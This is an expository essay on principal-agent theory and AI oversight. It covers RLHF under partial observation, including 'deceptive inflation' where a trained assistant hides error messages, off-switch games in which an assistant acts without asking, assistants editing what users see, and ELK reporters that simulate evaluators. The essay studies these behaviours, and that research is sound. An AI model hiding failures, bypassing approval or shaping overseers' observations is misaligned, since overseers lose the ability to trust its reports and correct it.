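When an agent acts repeatedly, the principal can also threaten to withhold later payments if events take a suspicious course. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that takes many hidden actions in a row and plans ahead. Basing payments only on the current situation does not give the principal the best result, because the principal does better by using such threats. To do this, the principal can keep a single running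 figure, the amount of future benefit promised to the agent, instead of storing the whole history.

### When only part of the work leaves a measurement

Holmstrom's repairman has one task. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmstrom, 2016) describes a later move to models in which employees have several tasks and firms steer them by much more than pay. The central paper is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), whose leading example is paying teachers based on test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that the tests cover. Both can be right, because a bonus can make teachers work harder and also shift their effort toward what is tested.

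The mechanism is easiest to see when an hour of work costs the agent the same whichever task it goes to. An agent who divides effort $t_1$ and $t_2$ between two tasks then maximises

$$\alpha_1 t_1 + \alpha_2 t_2 - C(t_1 + t_2)$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the bonuses per unit of effort and $C$ is the cost of the total. Every hour goes to the task with the higher bonus. If the second task leaves nothing to measure, $\alpha_2$ has to be zero, and even a small $\alpha_1$ draws all the effort away from it.

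A warehouse owner might monitor two workers through a scanner that counts packed parcels but doesn't register whether anyone checked the contents. The value of a day's work is $20\sqrt{PC}$, where $P$ is the hours of packing and $C$ the hours of checking, so unchecked parcels are worthless. For a fixed wage, each worker willingly works eight hours and divides them as the owner asks. A bonus per parcel raises each worker's day to ten hours.

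| Arrangement | Packing hours | Checking hours | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both workers on a fixed wage | 8 | 8 | 160 |
| Both workers on a bonus per parcel | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| One packer on a bonus, one checker on a fixed wage | 10 | 8 | 179 |

With the bonus for both, the scanner shows a record number of parcels on the worst day. The example is deliberately extreme. Workers who took some pride in checking would keep doing it despite a small bonus for packing, and the bonus would do no harm if packing and checking did not compete for the same hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, in general, the case for rewarding one activity weakens as competing activities become harder to measure, until a fixed wage can be best. They offer this as an explanation of why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output.

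The last row of the table illustrates their advice to put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the other tasks in another. Splitting the work here adds 19 units of value, from which the owner has to pay for the packer's two extra hours. A split only helps if the tasks can be separated, which is difficult in teaching, for example, where a school can't easily hire one teacher for spelling and another to encourage curiosity.

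A measure can also fail when the agent manipulates it directly. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave students the answers to a statewide test in order to improve a performance rating.

Employers can also restrict what people do, for example by forbidding private business during working hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat such rules as a substitute for bonuses and predict more performance pay for work done at home. Restrictions are harder to enforce from afar, so a distant employer has to rely more on bonuses. But distance also leaves more of the work unmeasured, which is when bonuses do the most damage. For instance, an employer who ties pay to photographs rewards whatever appears in them.

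### Inspecting some of the work

The overseer can sometimes pay to find out what happened. In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend analysed this as *costly state verification*. In his model, a borrower knows how a business has done, but the lender can find out only through an expensive audit. If audits follow a fixed rule, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The borrower owes a set sum, and the lender audits only if the borrower fails to repay it, then collects what there is. The lender needs to check only claims that the borrower could gain by making falsely, and a false claim to be poor would save the borrower money.

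An overseer can also inspect at random. Suppose an agent saves 10 by skipping a job and loses 100 if caught, while an inspection costs the overseer 20 and always uncovers a skipped job. Inspecting one job in ten removes the gain from skipping, since the expected loss is also 10. This costs the overseer an average of 2 per job, compared with 20 for inspecting every job. If the largest available penalty is only 20, the overseer has to inspect half the jobs.

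Random inspection works only if the evidence survives until the inspection and the agent can't predict which jobs the overseer will choose. The calculation also assumes that the agent weighs risks. A program in training might not, but low scores on the inspected attempts would have a similar effect if training includes enough of those attempts.

### What RLHF maximises

Lang and colleagues carried the hidden-action problem over to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In their model, the program sees the full state and the evaluator sees only observations. Each history $h$ has a true return $G(h)$, the sum of the rewards that the evaluator would assign to its states with full knowledge. An evaluator who sees a record $o$ forms a belief $B(h' \mid o)$ about how likely each history $h'$ is, and judges the record by the expected return under that belief:

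$$G_{\text{obs}}(h) = \sum_{h'} B(h' \mid O(h))\, G(h')$$

The evaluator then compares two records using the choice formula for RLHF, with these expected returns in place of $R_1$ and $R_2$. Standard RLHF treats the choices as judgements about what really happened. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model therefore learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. Training then selects the policy with the highest average apparent return, $J_{\text{obs}}$, rather than the highest average true return, $J$. The evaluators in this account are honest and may reason sensibly about what they see.

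For each history, the difference between appearance and truth is either an *overestimation error* or an *underestimation error*:

$$E^+(h) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(h) - G(h)) \qquad E^-(h) = \max(0,\, G(h) - G_{\text{obs}}(h))$$

The averages of these errors under a policy are $\overline{E}^+$ and $\overline{E}^-$. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, which here is the truly best policy.

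- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy looks better than the reference, and the evaluator overestimates it by more. Both $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $\overline{E}^+$ are higher.
- *Overjustification*: the policy is truly worse than the reference, but the evaluator underestimates it by less. Both $J$ and $\overline{E}^-$ are lower.

Overjustification gives the evaluator more information, but it can take time away from useful work. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has an hour a week to talk to an adviser. Fifteen minutes would be enough to report on last week's work, but the student spends the whole hour proving how much got done, leaving no time to plan the next step. Neither definition requires the program to intend anything.

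Their main theorem is that if a policy is optimal for appearances but not in truth, and the truly best policy is not optimal for appearances, the first must show at least one of the two failures relative to the second. The proof is short. For every history, $G_{\text{obs}} - G = E^+ - E^-$, so on average

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \overline{E}^+ - \overline{E}^-$$

The policy that training selects looks better than the truly best policy but performs worse, so the gap between its apparent and actual performance is larger. A larger gap requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

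### Hidden errors and needless logs

The software assistant that can discard error messages installs graphics drivers, worth 1 point to the user, and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. Hiding a failure subtracts another $r$ points, because the user minds not being told; here $r = 1$. The evaluator reads only the log. If the log mentions only the drivers, the assistant either stopped there or failed to install CUDA and hid the failure. Let $p_{\text{hide}}$ be the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure.

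The table gives average returns for two cases. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time and $p_{\text{hide}}$ is 0.5. In the second, it succeeds one time in ten, and the evaluator is more suspicious, with $p_{\text{hide}}$ at 0.9.

| After installing the drivers, the assistant | Case 1: true | Case 1: apparent | Case 2: true | Case 2: apparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
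| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, training selects the assistant that hides errors. A logged failure gives a total of −4. A hidden failure is actually worth −5, but the evaluator rates the silent log at −2, halfway between a hidden failure and an innocent stop. This overestimate of 3 points on half of the attempts, or 1.5 on average, is deceptive inflation. Training favours hiding errors whenever $p_{\text{hide}}$ is below $5/(5+r)$, which is 83% here.

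More suspicion doesn't solve the second case. The assistant should stop after the drivers, because CUDA will almost certainly fail. But stopping leaves the same log as a hidden failure, so the suspicious evaluator marks it down heavily. Training therefore selects the assistant that tries CUDA anyway and logs the failure, because a visible failure rules out a hidden one. This is overjustification, and no other value of $p_{\text{hide}}$ would help. As long as CUDA has some chance of success, trying it and hiding any error always looks better than stopping, because it sometimes produces a visible success and otherwise leaves the same log.

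In a second example, the assistant installs the programming language Python and may then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. NumPy is worth 5 points, and a failed attempt loses 1. By default, the installer shows only errors, so no output means either that the attempt succeeded or that there was no attempt. A verbose setting also records success, but in a long log that the user would prefer not to see, which reduces the value of a success to 4 points. If half of the attempts succeed, trying with the default setting adds an average of 2 points to the value of Python alone, and trying with the verbose setting adds 1.5.

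An evaluator who trusts a silent log 90% of the time credits it with 4.5 points for NumPy. Training then selects the assistant that never tries to install NumPy, because an attempt risks a visible error and can earn no more than silence. This meets the formal definitions of both deceptive inflation and overjustification. An evaluator who trusts a silent log only 10% of the time credits it with half a point, and training selects verbose logs. At no level of trust does training select the default setting, which is what the user wants.

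Lang and colleagues checked these predictions with a simulated evaluator, whose choices they calculated from the formula. They trained a reward model on 28 pairs of histories and then computed the best policy under that model. When they varied the evaluator's belief and the size of the penalty, the behaviour in the CUDA example switched exactly where the theory predicted. The NumPy example had four exceptions. These experiments confirm the calculations, but they involved no human evaluators and no language model, so they can't show how often such failures occur in practice. Later training runs on robots and language models provide better evidence of that.

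### What the feedback still reveals

Part of the fault lies in the assumption that the evaluator sees everything. A training system that knew the evaluator's belief $B$ could interpret the same choices differently, as judgements about what the evaluator thought had happened. Lang and colleagues ask how much of the true return function such a system could recover from unlimited comparisons. The answer is everything except a constant and a remainder that they call the *ambiguity*:

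$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$$

The first set, $\ker \mathbf{B}$, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every record. The second set, $\operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$, contains every return function that is a sum of rewards for individual states. A change in both sets is a possible difference in what the evaluator wants that would never affect any choice.

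The CUDA example contains such a change. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant arranged to suppress errors. The true value of both kinds of success is 10 points. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, values of 110 for success with errors suppressed and −90 for success with errors logged also average 10, so they fit every comparison as well as the true values do. A system that learned those values would train the assistant to hide errors. When half of the attempts succeed, the true loss compared with the best policy, or *regret*, is half of $r$, so it grows without limit the more the user minds hidden failures.

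In the NumPy example, the ambiguity disappears because records of failed attempts with and without Python show how much Python is worth by itself. If an evaluator with 10% trust values a silent log at half a point more than Python alone, a quiet success must be worth 5, since half a point is 10% of 5. Timing can also help. In another example, two hidden states look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time before something visible happens, and this difference is enough to work out the value of each.

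When Lang and colleagues repeated their experiments with a system given the evaluator's belief, it found the truly best policy in three of four cases, whereas standard RLHF failed in all four. It still hid errors in the first CUDA case, where more than one return function fits the feedback. The same ambiguity remains in the second CUDA case, and they attribute the success there to luck. They also construct a case where some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF would. Using the evaluator's belief is therefore a safe improvement only if the system also has a sensible way to choose among the return functions that fit, such as acting cautiously where they disagree.

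Nobody knows an evaluator's belief exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity vanishes, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred returns, but the multiplier on the error depends on the case and could be large. They also suggest remedies that avoid modelling beliefs. An overseer could combine many easily obtained partial views with a few full ones that take more effort, much as in random inspection, or question the program about what it has observed. Questioning it requires some way of getting truthful answers.

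### How much depends on the assumptions

Real evaluators do not follow the choice formula, which economists and computer scientists call *Boltzmann rationality*. Lang and colleagues regard assuming that they do as generous to RLHF, because people who choose less consistently would probably do no better. They also give an example in which no pattern of answers makes training select the best action. That action usually produces the same picture as a mediocre one, but occasionally it goes wrong and produces the picture that a third action always produces. Training selects the mediocre action if evaluators prefer the first picture and the third action if they prefer the second, because each of those actions produces its picture every time.

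The theorem about the two failures assumes that the same state always produces the same observation. Random errors in observation can change the result, sometimes for the better. Suppose two actions are worth −1 and 2, and the evaluator's sensor identifies the action correctly two times in three. An evaluator who initially considers both actions equally likely rates the two readings at 0 and 1. A system that knows the error rate can work backwards from this gap of 1 to the true gap of 3. It can't make this correction when two histories always look alike.

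The most important assumption is that the evaluator does not know the policy. An evaluator who knew it exactly and reasoned perfectly would have calibrated beliefs, so apparent and true returns would be equal on average. In the first CUDA case, an evaluator who knew that the assistant always hides errors would recognise every silent log as a failure, and the apparent return from hiding errors would fall from 4.5 to the true 3. An evaluator who knew that the assistant always stops would rate stopping at its true value of 1. Trying CUDA and logging errors would then correctly rank highest, at 3.5.

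Holmstrom's model lets the principal work out how a rational agent will respond to the pay rule, so hidden action reduces effort but doesn't mislead the principal about how much effort to expect. Evaluators in RLHF have no such calculation, and their beliefs about what it means when a log shows nothing go out of date as training changes the policy.

### Modelling what evaluators believe

Lang and colleagues concede that nobody assigns probabilities to complete histories of a computer system. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these histories with features, such as whether a piece of code works or contains a security hole. The evaluator's belief is a list of how strongly each feature seems to be present, and the evaluator's score adds up the value of each one. This approach also covers evaluators who can see everything but don't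 understand it.

In one example, an evaluator scores four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. None of the four scores depends on security holes, so the feedback fits a reward function that favours them just as well as one that penalises them. Adding a fifth piece of code, with a hole that the evaluator does notice, resolves the ambiguity. If the evaluator gives 1 point to code that seems to work and −9 to code that works but has a visible hole, the system can infer that a hole is worth −10 and apply this penalty to the hole that the evaluator missed.

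In general, the ambiguity disappears if combinations of the evaluator's beliefs across all the observations can reproduce the true features of every possible history. The evaluator therefore does not have to catch every fault, but must recognise each kind of fault in at least one case. The system needs to know much more than the evaluator, because it must know both which features each piece of code really has and which ones the evaluator perceives. Something other than the evaluator must therefore be able to find the hole that the evaluator missed.

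Lang and Forré relax the second requirement somewhat. An exact model of the evaluator is unnecessary if a richer model can represent every combination of values and judgements that the exact one could, and if the richer model has no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large pretrained AI model, because interpretability researchers have found that linear maps can translate such representations into concepts that people recognise. The proposal is preliminary, and they report no experiments. It would also fail for any fault that the pretrained model does not represent, which may well include faults that human evaluators miss.

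## When the agent knows more than the overseer

The failures in reinforcement learning from human feedback come from training that favours the overseer's approval over the principal's real interests. Giving an agent exactly its principal's goals solves the problem in the economic theory of hidden action, but it doesn't settle what the agent should do when it and its overseer have seen different things. Even an agent with those goals can then have good reason to act without permission or to keep information from the overseer.

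Researchers study such agents with *assistance games*, in which a person and an AI assistant receive the same payoff but may have different information. In the examples below, the user is both principal and overseer, and the assistant is the agent.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the *off-switch game* in 2017 to work out when an assistant would let its user turn it off. The assistant is considering one action. It can take the action at once, switch itself off, or wait for the user to approve the action or press the switch. Both players receive $u$ if the action goes ahead and nothing if it doesn't. The user knows $u$, but the assistant knows only how likely each value is.

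Suppose $u$ is equally likely to be 4 or −2. Acting at once yields 1 on average, and switching off yields 0. Waiting yields 2, because the user approves the action when it is worth 4 and stops it when it would cost 2. In general,

$$E[\max(u, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[u],\, 0)$$

The average payoff when a fully informed user decides is at least as high as the best the assistant can do alone. An assistant that is unsure what the user wants therefore has its own reason to leave the off switch working.

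The argument depends on the user knowing everything relevant that the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that condition. In its version, the state is random and each player receives a separate observation of it. The assistant then acts, waits or switches itself off, and if it waits, the user says yes or no to the action. Both players receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead. Waiting for the user's answer does not itself reduce the payoff, and both players know the rules. Acting at once counts as disabling the off switch, because the user gets no chance to press it.

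In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The assistant gets code for the job from another program. It is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which it got. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

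| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the old system, while legacy code on the new system merely fails to delete the files.

If the assistant always waits, the user learns nothing about the code from its question. On version 1.0, approval would yield +3 or −5, an average of −1, so the user refuses. On version 2.0, it would yield −1 or +5, an average of 2, so the user approves. The pair therefore earns nothing on version 1.0 and either −1 or +5 on version 2.0, an average of 1 across the four cases.

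They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The user answers as before, but they now also earn the 3 points for legacy code on version 1.0, a job that a cautious user would have refused. The average rises to 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. A user who gets a question can now also infer that the code is modern.

Always asking therefore loses three quarters of a point per job. An overseer who doubts the assistant's goals may well want to accept that loss, but the theory can't justify doing so in terms of the shared payoff.

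### When the assistant can always wait

Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait, at no cost, if its observations are *redundant*. This means that they add nothing about the state to what the user's observation already reveals:

$$P(s \mid o_{\text{user}}, o_{\text{assistant}}) = P(s \mid o_{\text{user}})$$

The user doesn't need to know the whole state, as long as the assistant's view is a garbled copy of the user's, in Blackwell's sense. The original off-switch game meets this condition because its assistant knows nothing that the user doesn't.

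The result also holds with the roles reversed. If the user's observations are redundant, the assistant never needs to wait. This is awkward for remote oversight, because an overseer's observations are redundant if the overseer has only part of the machine's own sensor feed to go on. Such an overseer's approval can't improve the outcome if the machine shares the principal's goals and reasons perfectly. In practice, overseers often know something the machine doesn't, such as what the principal would object to. They may also be there because nobody has confirmed that the machine shares the principal's goals.

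The players can reach these extremes with a full communication channel. If the assistant can send everything it has observed, the user can make every decision. In the file example, the assistant would tell the user the type of code and always wait, and the average payoff would be 2.

### More information, fewer questions

Between the extremes, it seems natural that a better-informed user would receive more requests for approval. Garber and colleagues refute this with a variant of the file example. There are now three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

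| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the user sees only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2. If it starts with 1, approving would lose three quarters of a point on average, so the user refuses. The user approves version 2.0. The assistant's best policy is to wait for the user's decision with both types of code, which gives an average payoff of 1.

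If the user can now see the full version number but the assistant still always waits, the user will refuse on version 1.0 and approve on the other two, for an average of 7/6. But the refusal on version 1.0 blocks type A code that would have earned a point. The assistant can earn that point by running type A code without asking, and it loses nothing on the other versions because the user would have approved type A code there anyway. The average rises to 4/3, and the assistant asks half as often as it did when the user knew less.

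Giving the assistant less information can also make it ask permission less often. Garber and colleagues describe a bug-fixing assistant that can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, and asks permission in two of the three cases. If it can no longer tell "some" from "many", its best policy is to ask only when there are few, and the average payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

A narrow channel has a stranger effect, shown in the next example. The user observes the row, the assistant observes the column, and all twelve combinations are equally likely. The payoffs are adapted from Garber and colleagues, whose published numbers make asking less and always asking equally good. A slightly higher payoff for row 3 and column Z breaks that tie here.

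| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Row 2 | −20 | 10 | −2 |
| Row 3 | −20 | −20 | 3 |
| Row 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Before acting or waiting, the assistant may send the user one message from a fixed set. The best it can do depends on the size of that set:

| Possible messages | Best policy for the assistant | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | always wait | 5 |
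| 2 | wait on X and Y, act alone on Z | 6.58 |
| 3 | always wait | 6.92 |

Without informative messages, the user approves only in row 4. With two messages, the assistant uses them to tell X from Y, where a wrong approval loses 20 points. If it also waited on Z, it would have to use the same message for Z as for X or Y, and the confusion would lower the average to 6.5. Acting alone on Z is slightly better, even though it sometimes loses 2 points. A third message removes the conflict. Garber and colleagues make X and Y rarer and adjust the payoffs to match, which produces cases where the assistant with the narrow channel almost never waits.

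An overseer who upgrades a link and then receives fewer requests for approval can't tell from the number alone whether the agent is evading control or making better use of the link.

### Hiding things for the user's benefit

An assistant often controls what the user sees as well as what happens. It can therefore interfere with the user's observations by choosing an action that leaves the user less informed than an otherwise equivalent action would. Emmons and colleagues found three reasons for an assistant to do this even when it shares the user's goals.

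One reason for an assistant to hide information from a user is to pass on something that only the assistant knows. Suppose a user asks a computer which of ten versions of CUDA, the graphics-card software, are available to install. Only some of the available versions work with the other software on the machine, and only the assistant knows which. It can't send messages, but it can remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove every version that wouldn't work. If six versions are available and two of them work, removing the other four raises the chance that a user choosing at random picks a working version from one in three to 100%. This works even if the user doesn't know that the assistant changed the list.

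An assistant may also distort what the user sees in order to learn what the user wants. Suppose a user has to choose between two computers in a shared cluster. The user cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only a little about who made the ordinary ones. Both computers have ordinary processors, so if the display is accurate, the user's choice shows the assistant only which manufacturer the user prefers. If the assistant makes one of them look like a graphics machine, the choice shows which type of processor the user prefers, and the assistant can use that when it later schedules jobs alone. The user may end up with the less preferred manufacturer this time, but gains more from the later scheduling.

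The remaining reason to withhold information is to spare an error-prone user a harder choice. A user must choose between two settings for a command. The better one is worth either 1 or 7 points, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth nothing. The assistant can show the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which setting is better. Suppose the user follows the choice formula from RLHF, which makes mistakes more common as the options get closer in value. With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 points on average, and the user picks it 98% of the time, for an expected 3.93 points. With the manual, the user almost never errs when the better setting is worth 7 points but errs 27% of the time when it is worth 1, for an expected 3.86 points. The summary gives a slightly higher expected score, but this advantage depends entirely on the assumed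 model of human error.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopping game to see how these pressures combine. Each of five products has two qualities. The user sees one quality of every product, the assistant sees the other quality of some of them, and the assistant can hide products from the user. When the assistant had no private information, hiding anything lowered the payoff. The more the assistant knew, the more products it was worth hiding. When the user chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide all but one product, in effect choosing for the user.

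### Judging a whole policy

The assistant removed information from the list of CUDA versions, yet the user ended up knowing more. Emmons and colleagues explain this by distinguishing single actions from whole policies. Removing entries interferes as a single action, since a user who knows only that some are missing has lost information. But if the user knows that the assistant always removes the incompatible versions, the shortened list shows which versions are compatible, which the full list would not, so the policy does not interfere.

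Every assistance game has at least one optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy doesn't interfere with the user's observations. The proof starts from an optimal pair in which it does interfere, and replaces the assistant's policy with a more informative one. If the user needs the vaguer observation, the user can add the noise back. A perfectly rational user therefore never loses by receiving more information, as in Blackwell's theorem for a single decision maker.

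However, the user has to follow the matching policy, which may be absurd. In the cluster example, the user could pick the first machine to signal that they like graphics processors and the second to signal the opposite, regardless of which machine is better. No one would do this without agreeing to it beforehand. If users pick what they like best, the assistant has to mislead them to learn the same thing, and its policy then interferes as well.

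Communication is a more practical remedy. If the assistant can send the user everything it knows, it doesn't need to edit the list, because it can name the versions that work. If the user can also send everything back, the assistant doesn't need to stage a false choice. Communication doesn't help in the manual example, because the assistant there knows nothing that the user doesn't. Emmons and colleagues' theorems also assume that messages take no time or effort and are perfectly understood. Because reading takes time and people misread, the researchers expect interference to matter even where an assistant can send ordinary text.

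An overseer still has to tell helpful editing from harmful editing. An assistant might shorten a list to save the user trouble, or it might do so to conceal a failure, which would be deceptive inflation. The two lists can look the same. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants disclose when they have filtered something and let users override the filter. That is sensible, but the overseer has to be able to trust the disclosure, which also comes from the agent.

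### What the idealised games can establish

Critics had already questioned several of the assumptions in the original off-switch game. Garber and colleagues cite Freedman and Gleave, who showed in 2022 that the game's main results hold only if asking carries no penalty. The file example shows why. When the assistant has modern code, waiting earns 2.5 points on average, while acting alone or switching off earns nothing. If interrupting the user subtracts more than 2.5 points, the assistant should stop asking. Remote operators are usually busy, so a realistic penalty for interrupting them makes the case for waiting weaker than the games suggest.

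The game of Garber and colleagues also has only one decision, while the framework of Emmons and colleagues allows many. Repeated decisions could help, because an overseer who sees the results of past actions learns how far to trust the agent. But the agent also learns, and once it has worked out everything the overseer knows, it gains nothing by asking.

Both papers mostly study users who know the assistant's policy and respond perfectly to it. Garber and colleagues also consider a user who decides as if the assistant's question carried no information. The examples with more informed users and less informed assistants still work, but more information can now make the outcome worse, which it could not do when the user responded perfectly. In their example, a user who sees all the available detail becomes too cautious and earns an average of 1/3, while one who sees less earns 1/2. An assistant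 serving that user would have a reason to withhold the detail.

Shared payoffs are the least realistic assumption, but they strengthen the main conclusion. A single counterexample refutes the hope that an agent with the principal's goals would always accept correction and always show what it sees, and giving the agent selfish goals as well would hardly restore that hope. Garber and colleagues add that the payoff in such a model may capture only what the user is trying to maximise at that moment, not everything the user cares about. An agent that bypasses the off switch to raise that payoff could still do harm.

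The games do not measure how often any of this happens, and Garber and colleagues ask whether their examples are natural. Finding the best pair of policies in their game is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Real agents may therefore never find the policies that the theorems describe.

### Asking the agent

A communication link that let the agent send everything it knows would remove much of the problem, provided that the agent told the truth. In an assistance game, the agent has no reason to mislead the overseer because they share a payoff. In practice, developers have to train a system to answer honestly, including about things they can't check.

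*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) made this into a research problem, usually called ELK. It describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that picks actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some actions would look good only because they tamper with the cameras. The model may represent the tampering internally, since it has to predict the footage, but the footage doesn't show it. The problem is to train the model to report such facts.

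The running example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is a vault run by an AI model that guards a diamond, with a camera pointed at the pedestal. A thief could put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond in place, and then take the real one. The developers want a *reporter*, a program that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter can answer all of those cases correctly. The *direct translator* puts into words what the model represents, while the *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

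| What happened | The video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | the diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief took it openly | an empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief took it behind a screen | the diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The developers can label the first two rows with confidence, and the reporters agree on both. As in the earlier sections, let $y(h)$ be the truth in history $h$ and $g(O(h))$ a viewer's best guess from the record. If training uses only histories with $g(O(h)) = y(h)$, both reporters get every training answer right. They differ only where the viewer would be wrong, and those cases are missing from the training data.

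Careless labelling makes things worse because it leads training to favour the wrong reporter. Suppose the screen fools the developers in 2% of the cases they label, so those labels are wrong. The direct translator then scores 98% and the human simulator scores 100%. The agent's answers, like its work, can then look right when they are wrong.

More sensors help against a particular thief, but the underlying problem remains. With a scale under the pedestal, the simulator would predict what people believe when they have both the video and the weight. A thief who leaves a glass copy of the right weight would fool those people, so the simulator would give the same wrong answer.

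### Proposals and counterexamples

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that published the problem, offered prizes for solutions. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in all. It judged each proposal by looking for a counterexample, a conceivable model for which the proposed training would still produce a bad reporter.

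One group of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers change with the model's internal state even when the video stays the same. The simplest human simulator would fail that test. But a human simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many situations that fit the video, so that its answers vary without being more truthful.

Another proposal, based on continuity, was to penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly between similar situations. Suppose a thief raises the screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator would report each theft in much the same way. The simulator would report the thefts until the screen went up too fast for the camera, and then report that the diamond was safe. However, it is hard to define "similar" for the inside of a model.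 If the model stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its internal state but greatly changes the meaning, so the direct translator's answers would change abruptly too.

A third idea was to reward reporters whose answers are useful to another AI, since the truth about the vault should be more useful than a viewer's mistaken belief. But a reporter could give false answers and still pass useful information to the other AI through its choice of words.

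The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted a method that works in the worst case, so it rejected any proposal that could conceivably fail. That standard is stricter than the one engineers usually apply, and some of the rejected ideas might work well on real systems. ARC gave prizes to proposals that survived every counterexample it had already listed, and found new counterexamples to those proposals. The hardest cases involve a model whose concepts don't match ours. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the problem, identifies the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. If nothing in the AI's model corresponds to diamonds, someone has to decide what would count as an honest answer about a diamond.

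### Where the problem stands in 2026

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* using *causal influence diagrams*, graphs that show how facts, decisions and rewards depend on one another. A fact is *latent* for someone who can't observe it directly. An agent can know more than its overseer even when both receive the same data. Suppose a drone streams its laser measurements to an operator. The size and shape of nearby objects are latent for both, but the drone's software can infer them from the measurements and the operator can't.

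An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the one the agent considers most likely. The two can differ when the agent is mistaken. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, they coincide for a sufficiently capable and well-informed agent. Overseers may therefore be tempted to reward true answers and expect honesty to follow.

Two further theorems count against that hope. If evaluators make mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally in training and under any change of conditions will simulate the evaluators. If the evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that simulates them. The second theorem applies to any method that selects agents only by how well they perform in training. For example, a program that checks code might learn from an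 engineer's verdicts. Even if all those verdicts are right, the program may have learned either to find faults or to predict the engineer, and the difference appears only with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The paper's title overstates its result, because the theorem shows only that training an agent from behaviour alone can't guarantee honesty, not how likely that training is to fail. A method could still produce honest agents nearly every time, for example if honest reporting is easier for a network to learn than simulating a person. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that use more than behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on the agent's internal workings. They don't offer a solution, and they set aside the mismatch of concepts by assuming that humans and agents divide the world into the same variables.

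An earlier experiment shows how looking inside a model could help. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They applied *linear probes*, simple formulas fitted to a network's internal signals, and these usually recovered the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one. But the researchers had planted the errors and knew the correct answers. If the labels used to fit a probe reflected evaluators' blind spots, the probe could learn to predict the evaluators' judgments instead of the right answers.

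*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes that a model use a language that separates statements of fact, such as "the diamond is in the vault", from statements about what somebody says, such as "the guard says that the diamond is in the vault". The model has to express the hidden causes behind its predictions as statements of fact. Training rewards these statements for improving the predictions and penalises them if their probabilities contradict one another. An overseer could then ask the model whether the diamond is in the vault, instead of what the guard says about it. The paper describes this as a partial mitigation because it only covers knowledge that the model can put into words.

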